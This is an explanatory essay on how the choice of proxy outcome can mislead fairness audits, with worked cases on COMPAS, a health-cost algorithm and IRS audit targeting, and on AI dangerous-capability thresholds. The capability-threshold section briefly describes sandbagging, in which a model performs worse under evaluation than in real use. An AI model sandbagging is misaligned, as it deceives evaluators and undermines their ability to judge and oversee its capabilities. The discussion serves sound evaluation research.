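# How the choice of measured outcome can mislead fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations

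## What an audit or evaluation measures, and what it is taken to show

A fairness audit checks whether an algorithm treats groups of people, such as races or sexes, differently. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Different people run the two, for different reasons, and mostly read different research.

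Fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations follow the same logic, though. In both, someone wants to know about something that nobody can observe directly, such as how ill a patient is, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, or how much a model would help a person trying to make a weapon. Social scientists call this a construct. The auditor or evaluator instead measures a proxy, which is already on record or easy to score, and checks whether the results are equal across groups or whether the score is below a cut-off. The verdict, however, is about the construct. A company announces that its algorithm is fair when it knows only that error rates measured against arrest records were equal across groups, or that its model is not dangerous when it knows only that the model answered fewer than a certain number of questions correctly. Whether the verdict follows from the measurement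 depends on how the proxy relates to the construct, and neither check tests that relationship.

### Labels and disparity audits

The predictive algorithms that auditors examine are trained on records of people whose outcome is already known. Each record contains facts that were available when a decision was made about the person, such as age or prior convictions, and one later outcome, called the label or target variable. The developer adjusts the algorithm until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, then tests it on records that were not used for fitting. The algorithm then scores new people, whose outcome is not yet known. Each score is a forecast of the label, regardless of what the vendor calls the product.

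For example, American courts use a scoring system called COMPAS to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." Police arrest some people who committed no crime and never catch some who did, so predicting arrest is not quite the same as predicting crime.

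A disparity audit compares an algorithm's scores, errors or decisions between groups. The simplest version compares selection rates, the share of each group that the algorithm picks for, say, an interview or a place in a programme. This needs no outcome data, so it cannot show whether the algorithm picked the right people. Comparing error rates does require outcome data. For an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, the error rates are the share of defendants with no new arrest whom it had marked as high risk, and the share of those with a new arrest whom it had marked as low risk. An audit can also check calibration, which starts from the score rather than the outcome. An algorithm is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Among defendants with a score of seven, for example, the same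 proportion of each group would have a new arrest.

These comparisons can disagree about one and the same algorithm. Jacobs and Wallach recount how an investigation by Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly marked white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk mark carried the same probability of recidivism for both groups. (This is predictive parity, which amounts to calibration for a single yes-or-no mark.) Both could be right, for an arithmetical reason. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *t* the share of those people whom the algorithm marks as high risk, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it marks as high risk by mistake. The chance that a marked person has a new arrest is then

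$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2 in both groups, the error rates are equal, but the chance that a mark is correct is 0.8 in a group where *p* is 0.5 and only 0.5 in a group where *p* is 0.2. Whenever groups differ in *p*, equal error rates mean that the mark is more reliable in one group than in the other, unless the algorithm raises no false alarms. Jacobs and Wallach interpret the dispute as one about values, because each side had a different idea of fairness and no calculation could settle which was better.

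Both sides also counted a defendant as a reoffender if the records showed a new arrest, and this shared choice is more troubling than their disagreement. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the label overstates Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants'. Neither side's calculation can reveal this error, because both treat the label as the truth. Comparing COMPAS with other risk scores doesn't help either. Jacobs and Wallach note that other models that also use arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, and that agreement would be falsely reassuring. Bias of this kind, in which the chosen label departs from the construct by different amounts for different groups, is called label choice bias. The best-known example is a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

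### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones at a given time, test them for dangerous capabilities. They give the models multiple-choice questions and practice hacking tasks, hire experts to probe them, and sometimes run trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which state what the company will do if the results are bad.

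OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which describe in words what a model could do or help someone do. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. The word "counterfactual" means that the construct is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. (OpenAI's stated baseline is the set of tools available in 2021.) If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits to having safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also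 commits to having safeguards during development, and to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Nobody can test the biological threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a pathogen. OpenAI therefore begins with automated tests "designed to measure proxies", each with an "indicative threshold", a performance level set in advance. Under its framework, OpenAI uses a model's scores against these thresholds as evidence of whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, which describes a danger in the world. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert probing and laboratory studies. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it may also conclude that the model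 lacks High capability and recommend no further action.

OpenAI qualifies this finding by also basing it on a judgement of all the available evidence. To get close to what a determined attacker could extract, the company uses its best tools to test versions of the model that almost never refuse. Even so, it regards any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is an odd basis for clearing a model because the model may be capable of more.

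The ratings have practical effects. OpenAI first rated a model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI later gave a specialised model the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. The wording of the thresholds may change, as Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for classing models by systemic risk, and that developers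 of models in the higher class take on many more duties.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of proxies long before computer scientists did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users claim it does. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the idea with an invented example, in which a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation justifies using the test to predict sweating, but not calling it a test of proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating when they fail. The investigator needs other evidence to choose between these interpretations. In the example, the scores also correlate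 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but have almost no relation to career aims. These results support the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one, but don't settle the question permanently.

In this example the original correlation stays the same, but the claim changes, and so does the evidence it needs. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They also thought that when a practitioner wants to base decisions on a test, the burden of proof falls on the test. But they did not object to a measure just because it began as a proxy. The mercury thermometer began as a proxy for how hot things feel. It turned out to be steadier than the sense of touch and more closely tied to the physics, and people now trust it more.

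Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a measurement can miss its construct. It can be too narrow, leaving out something important, or it can be contaminated, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Contamination may push scores down, as when a history exam in difficult prose penalises poor readers, or up, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Both have close counterparts in AI testing. A model scores below its ability if it refuses a question or gets the answer format wrong, and above it if the questions were in its training data.

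Jacobs and Wallach brought this body of thought to algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists mostly judge an algorithm by its predictions on held-back data, which is a good test of how well it forecasts the label and no test at all of whether the label is the right one. Jacobs and Wallach proposed seven aspects of construct validity to fill the gap. Later writers on AI evaluation cut the subject up differently, and four kinds of validity cover most of what matters for audits and capability tests:

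- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct. Income alone is a weak measure of social and economic status because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation.
- Criterion validity is agreement with an outcome or an established measure that people already accept. If the outcome comes later, the usual name is predictive validity: an employer has no interest in whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but a block test is useful if high scorers turn out to be better workers.
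- External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings. A model that does well on multiple-choice science questions may do worse when it has to write the answers itself.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the scores. When school districts judge teachers by their pupils' test results, teachers have a reason to teach to the test.

Specialists disagree about how these are related. Messick treated all of them as aspects of construct validity, and held that a harmful consequence counts against a test only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Salaudeen and colleagues treat them as separate, and argue that a score that reliably predicts a useful outcome can be valid for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what the score measures. Their position is more convenient for anyone who has to decide about a model soon, but it requires checking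 the prediction against the outcome, which nobody can do for mass-casualty weapons.

### Two inferences

The reasoning behind a clean fairness audit is usually "equal on the proxy, so equal on the construct." For calibration one can write down exactly what this requires. Call the label *Y* and the construct *C*, put them on the same scale, and let *d* be the average amount by which the label falls short of the construct for people in group *g* with score *s*. Then

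$$E[C \mid s, g] = E[Y \mid s, g] + d_g(s)$$

If the algorithm is calibrated, the first term on the right is the same for both groups, so the difference in the construct between two people with the same score, one from group A and one from group B, is on average *d* for A minus *d* for B. The inference is sound when the two shortfalls are equal at every score. A label that understates everybody's need by the same amount is therefore adequate, but even a label that correlates closely with need is not if it understates one group's need more than the other's. The condition is stricter for error rates, because even an equal rate of wrong labels distorts them by different amounts when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

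Self-reported height is a simple example. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, but that men do so more often and by larger amounts. If a man and a woman report the same height, they are equal on the proxy, but the man is probably shorter. Nobody could discover this from the reported heights alone; someone would have to measure the people. Similarly, an auditor who has only scores and labels cannot estimate *d* without a second measure of the construct from another source.

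People usually infer from a capability evaluation that a model scoring below the test's cut-off is also below the danger threshold in the world. This assumes that any model dangerous enough to cross the threshold would have scored above the cut-off. Harmless models may score above it too, so a test can raise many false alarms and still be good for ruling out danger. But the test must not require anything that a dangerous model could do without. If it requires a model to recall a fact that an attacker could look up, or to work unaided where an attacker would have software and colleagues, a model can fail it and still be of great help to the attacker. The cut-off must also be low enough. Salaudeen and colleagues remark that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of a mistake.

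The score must also be close to the best that anyone could get from the model. Weak prompting or missing tools can lower it, and so can "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the capabilities it studies, and says that it would respond by using methods that overcome sandbagging or by making a conservative upper estimate of the true score. Even the evaluators' best effort goes out of date, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release. A score that was safely below the threshold when tested may not be months later, although the model is the same.

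## A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Outsiders can rarely check a label against a second measure of the construct, because companies keep their algorithms and data private. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* by working with a large academic hospital that used a commercial algorithm. They had the scores, the input data, the label and the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with both the label and how ill people were.

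The algorithm picks patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which aim to treat worsening conditions before they become emergencies. They give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to decide whom to offer a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the one they studied, but *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (Star Tribune, 2019) identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum.

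Ideally, a hospital would offer places to the patients whom the programme would help most. But it can't observe how the same patient would fare both with and without the programme, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to forecast need. Insurance records don't measure need directly, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. Cost was an easy choice because, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it summarizes a person's needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

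The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, which record age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. At the hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary-care doctor received background information and was asked to consider whether the programme would help.

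The study covered patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015 under contracts that made it partly responsible for their costs. It included 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white. Their average age was 51, and all were insured, about seven in ten through a commercial plan and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

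### The same test on two outcomes

Comparing selection rates would not have suggested bias against Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the people above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Black patients in the sample were also sicker, averaging 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20 for white patients. Whether 17.7% was too high or too low depends on how ill the selected patients were compared with those left out.

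Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration instead. Let *R* be the risk score, *Y* an outcome, *W* and *B* the white and Black patients, and *E* an average. The algorithm is free of bias in this sense if, at every score,

$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B]$$

The formula works for any outcome, and they used it with two.

The algorithm passed the fairness test when *Y* was cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 in the year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. These differences are about 3% and 4%, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that one could call the algorithm unbiased by this measure.

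They then measured health instead of cost, using the number of active chronic conditions, and the algorithm failed. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients were considerably more ill than white patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many places this affected by simulating a hospital without the gap. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

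### Why an accurate cost forecast is biased on health

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and $1,500 on patients in another. An algorithm predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more. A patient in the first group qualifies with three conditions. A patient in the second group with three conditions costs $4,500, so she doesn't qualify until she develops a fourth. Comparing predicted with actual costs would reveal no bias, because everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 does cost $6,000. But at that predicted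 cost, patients in the second group have one more condition than patients in the first.

More generally, if the system spends *k* dollars per condition on a group, a member of that group with a perfectly accurate score *s* has *s/k* conditions. The gap in health between the two groups at the same score is

$$\frac{s}{k_2} - \frac{s}{k_1} = \frac{s}{1500} - \frac{s}{2000} = \frac{s}{6000}$$

The gap is one condition at a score of $6,000 and two at $12,000, so it is largest for the patients with the highest scores. It disappears only if the health system spends the same amount per condition on both groups. A better algorithm or more data would not shrink it, because the example already assumes perfect cost forecasts.

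Leaving out race doesn't help either, because the inputs include each patient's costs and procedures from the previous year. If a patient had three conditions and a bill of $4,500 last year, an algorithm can forecast another $4,500 without data on the patient's race.

The cost audit would fail even an algorithm that treated the groups equally on health. Suppose the hospital in the example instead ranked patients by their number of conditions and offered a place to anyone with at least three. People in both groups would then qualify at the same level of illness. But an auditor who checked the ranking against cost would find that patients with the same score cost $6,000 in one group and $4,500 in the other, and would conclude that the algorithm overrated the second group.

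Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why the hospital spent less on its Black patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage was not the reason. They suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to reach a clinic or to get time away from work and children, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that more of their care came late.

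### Training on other labels

To test whether a different label would change who gets selected, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained all three in the same way, without using race. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each algorithm, the table shows the share of all patients' costs and conditions that the top-scoring 3% accounted for, and the share of that group who were Black.

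| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences in performance were small. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions found patients who accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the one trained on total cost. A developer who compared only predictive performance would have had little reason to prefer one outcome to another, and would not have seen that the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

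Obermeyer and colleagues test for label choice bias by comparing that share directly. For two algorithms trained on different labels, with scores *R* and *R′*, and a threshold *t* that marks out high-risk groups of similar size, they ask whether

$$p(B \mid R > t) = p(B \mid R' > t)$$

If the two labels give different results, the choice of label affects who gets help. The comparison doesn't require agreement on which label is right, so it also can't show which one is. Anyone who prefers 26.7% (chronic conditions) to 14.1% (cost) has to argue that chronic conditions are closer to the programme's purpose than cost is.

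None of the retrained algorithms came near the simulation's 46.5%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm has to predict. It also replaced white patients only with Black ones, so a very ill white patient below the cut-off never took a healthier person's place. The 46.5% is best read as a measure of the size of the health gap. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the label.

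Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme, and they might have noticed which patients were more ill than their scores suggested. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have made the figure 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, though in their own test the difference was well within chance (P = 0.83). Taking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have made the group 26.9% Black, and ignoring the original scores to take those with the worst predicted health overall would have made it 29.2%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which clinic a patient attended, so doctors were not wholly responsible for the outcome.

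### The industry's own comparison

Before these findings were published, the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had paid for an independent comparison of such tools. In *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, Hileman and Steele (2016) tested 42 models from ten sources, including Impact Pro, on a random sample of a million people with commercial insurance. For models that forecast the next year, they calculated scores from 2012 claims and compared them with each person's costs in 2013.

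All their measures of accuracy used cost as the truth. They calculated how much of the variation in people's spending each model explained, how far its forecasts were off on average, and how well it picked out the 1% of people who would spend most. They also checked for bias, using what they call a predictive ratio:

$$\text{predictive ratio} = \frac{\text{mean risk score of the group}}{\text{mean actual cost of the group}}$$

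Both quantities are scaled so that the population average is 1. A ratio of 100% means, in their words, that a model is "perfectly unbiased" for the group on average. They calculated the ratio for groups defined by illness, age and sex, level of spending, generosity of insurance plan, and region.

Race was not on that list, but adding it would probably not have exposed the problem. In the invented example above, both groups have a predictive ratio of 100% because the algorithm predicts everyone's cost perfectly. At the real hospital, Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, so the ratio for each race should also have been close to 100%. The industry's check and its product both used cost as a proxy for need, so a tool could score perfectly on the check while repeating the proxy's error.

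The actuaries had a good reason to measure cost. Under the Affordable Care Act, American insurers whose customers are healthier than average pay insurers whose customers are sicker, and Hileman and Steele wanted to know which models were suitable for setting these payments. The payments are meant to cover insurers' costs, so for that purpose cost is close to being the construct itself. Hileman and Steele also advised users to choose a measure that suited their problem. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, inferring a fair payment from these scores is much safer than inferring a patient's need for a nurse.

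Vendors still had a commercial interest in doing well on the comparison. Milliman (2016), a consulting firm, announced in a press release that its software had "topped the competition". To move up the ranking, a firm had to predict cost more accurately, and predicting illness better would not by itself have improved its position.

### How well the finding holds up

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, with a weakness similar to that of cost. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients had less access to care, more of their illnesses would be missing from their records, and the measured gap in health would be too small. The measured gap could instead be too large if, for example, emergency departments recorded diagnoses more readily than ordinary clinics, since Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year and white patients averaged 0.19.

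Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, which don't depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. A laboratory result exists only if somebody ordered the test, so access to care still has some influence on these measures, but it is hard to see how this could produce a gap in the same direction on all five.

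Some conditions also cost more to treat than others, and a simple count misses this. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same illnesses, rather than the same number of illnesses, the spending gap shrank from $1,801 to $1,144. More than a third of the original gap therefore came from differences in which illnesses people had. The remaining $1,144 may understate the gap between equally sick patients, because the blood tests suggest that Black patients' illnesses were more severe, and severe illness normally costs more to treat.

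A harder objection is that the patients with the greatest need may not be the ones who benefit most. Neither cost nor illness measures benefit. Someone with six chronic conditions may be too ill for a care manager to make much difference, while someone with two might avoid an emergency because a care manager noticed a missed prescription. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating the programme's effect on each individual, which they did not do. Their evidence establishes that the algorithm underrated Black patients' illness, but not that patients chosen by an algorithm trained on a different outcome would gain more from the programme.

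The evidence on how care-management programmes work is still a reason not to use total cost as the label. According to the research that Obermeyer and colleagues review, these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a reasonable proxy for benefit, perhaps a better one than the number of chronic conditions. With avoidable cost as the label, Black patients made up 21.0% of the top group, compared with 26.7% under chronic conditions and 14.1% under total cost. Judged against either alternative, total cost selects too few Black patients, but the size of the shortfall depends on which alternative a hospital finds more convincing.

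Total cost is a questionable label even for a hospital that cares only about its budget. The hospital in this study had contracts that gave it a financial stake in what its patients' care cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues agree that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a programme intended partly to save money. If the only purpose were to find expensive patients, the algorithm would have done that without bias. But to save money, a hospital needs to find costs it can prevent, and a patient's total cost includes planned operations and other care that no nurse could or should prevent.

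### What the manufacturer and regulators did

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. This is a total for the whole data set, so it cannot be compared directly with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital. It does show that the disparity was not limited to that hospital.

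The researchers and the company then replaced future cost with a label that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training procedure. The excess fell from 48,772 chronic conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was expected, because the new label included health and success was measured in chronic conditions. But the size of the reduction shows that the insurance data already contained most of what the algorithm needed to rank patients more fairly, without adding race as an input or inventing a new statistical method.

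Optum publicly defended the product. In a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the company thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were supposed to consider the cost model alongside other information, above all the doctor's expertise. In the version of the statement published by Healthcare Finance News, Optum also called the hospital's use of the model misleading. The study's figures give little support to Optum's appeal to doctors' expertise, since the patients who enrolled after doctors had considered them had almost the same racial mix as patients drawn at random with the same scores.

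UnitedHealth Group also told the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That is correct, as the cost calibration test showed, but it does not justify using the scores to decide who needs extra care.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth almost immediately, on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", as Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker then asked two federal agencies and five of the largest health companies what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's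 office. The New York financial regulator has since told insurers to check their AI systems for unfair discrimination, as Newsday reported in *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, but that guidance covers underwriting and pricing, not the selection of patients for extra care.

It is unclear how much changed in practice. Obermeyer told senators in February 2024 that he had worked without pay with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm, but did not know whether the company was now selling the new version or the old one. He believed that hospitals and insurers were still using algorithms that predict cost, and had seen no evidence that anyone had withdrawn them. The hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), also includes a rough guess by Wyden, the committee's chair, that 100 million patients still faced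 discrimination. Obermeyer did not endorse that number when Wyden put it to him, and had given only a 2019 estimate of about 150 million patients a year. The hearing produced no agreement on a remedy. KFF Health News reported in *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* that Democrats wanted regulation and Republicans did not want to move quickly.

Obermeyer's written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), states that many of the biased algorithms remained in use, and that many developers still described cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". He expects the same bias against poorer patients, rural patients and anyone else who gets less care than they need. He proposed that public programmes such as Medicare should pay only for algorithms whose developers say plainly what the algorithms predict, and that the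 predictions should be tested on independent data. He has an interest in the second proposal because he co-founded a company that runs such tests, although it offers them free of charge. Under the first proposal, Optum could still have sold its cost model, but it would have had to call the score a forecast of cost.

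## Tax audits in the United States: one agency, several possible targets

The health-care algorithm predicted cost partly because insurance records contain no direct measure of need. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has better data. It mostly audits returns it considers suspect, but its National Research Program also examines a random sample of roughly 14,000 returns a year, almost line by line. These random audits find errors whether or not a return looked suspect. The agency therefore knows a good deal about every kind of error and has to choose which kind to pursue.

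Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied how that choice affects Black taxpayers. Their data covered about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Some of the team worked for the IRS or the Treasury. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, two years after the first working paper.

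### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black, using first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts from the share of Black people in the population and adjusts the odds for each clue. A first name that is three times as common among Black people as among others triples the odds. The method assumes the clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably false, but the results were similar when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

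They then turned the probabilities into a difference in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a filer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability, and takes the difference between its two ends. Let *b* be the estimated probability, *B* the filer's actual race (1 if Black, 0 if not), *Y* whether the IRS audited the return, and *D* the true difference in audit rates. In a large sample the two estimates are

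$$D_1 = D - \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}, \qquad D_2 = D + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. If both are positive, the first estimate is too low and the second is too high. Elzayn and colleagues found that both were positive in about 2.5 million tax records that they had matched to North Carolina voter records, which state race.

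By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, and by the second, 1.71% and 0.36%. The estimated difference was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, with Black taxpayers audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Most of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, which means that the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth at most $496 to a worker without children and $6,143 to one with three or more. The IRS audited about 1.45% of claimants, more than four times its rate for other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but in the researchers' main calculation that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Between 70% and 73% comes from unequal audit rates among the claimants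 themselves, about 3.0% for Black claimants and 1.0% for others on the first method. (Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%.)

An automated programme selects about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audits, and it does not use race as an input. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked at what the programme was designed to find.

### Three targets and four returns

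An agency that wants to minimize fruitless audits can rank returns by the chance that an audit will find an error above some small amount, and judge itself by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. It can instead rank returns by the dollars of refundable credits that people have probably claimed wrongly, or by the total tax they have probably under-reported, which includes wrongly claimed credits, omitted income and improper deductions.

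Suppose four people claim the EITC and the agency has time to audit one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the agency knows the chance of an error on each return and how much the error would be worth.

| Return | Likely mistake | Chance of an error | Expected credits wrongly claimed | Expected total under-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left out a small payment for casual work | 90% | 90% × $100 = $90 | 90% × $300 = $270 |
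| B | Claimed two children who live mostly elsewhere | 60% | 60% × $5,000 = $3,000 | 60% × $5,000 = $3,000 |
| C | Left out most of the income from a business | 50% | 50% × $3,000 = $1,500 | 50% × $20,000 = $10,000 |
| D | Claimed three children who live mostly elsewhere | 30% | 30% × $6,000 = $1,800 | 30% × $6,000 = $1,800 |

An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits picks A, one looking for wrongly claimed credits picks B, and one looking for missing tax picks C. Each choice is the best possible for its target, so better predictions could not settle whom to audit. C also shows why looking for wrongly claimed credits differs from looking for missing tax. C hides business income and so looks poor enough to qualify for the credit, but the credit is only a small part of what C owes.

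### What the simulations found

The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but public documents describe its main EITC programme as a search for people who do not qualify for refundable credits. To see what difference the choice of target made, the researchers treated the EITC claimants in the random audits as the whole population of claimants and selected 1.45% of them under different targets. They made the selections once with a statistical model's predictions and once with the true amounts. No agency knows the true amounts in advance, but using them separates the effect of the target from that of prediction errors.

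| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Under-reporting found per year | Cost of examiners' time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credits wrongly claimed | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| True credits wrongly claimed | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted total under-reporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
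| True total under-reporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

The first row is close to the IRS's actual audit rates, which supports the view that the agency was in effect targeting credits. Selecting audits by total under-reporting instead reverses the disparity and finds far more missing tax.

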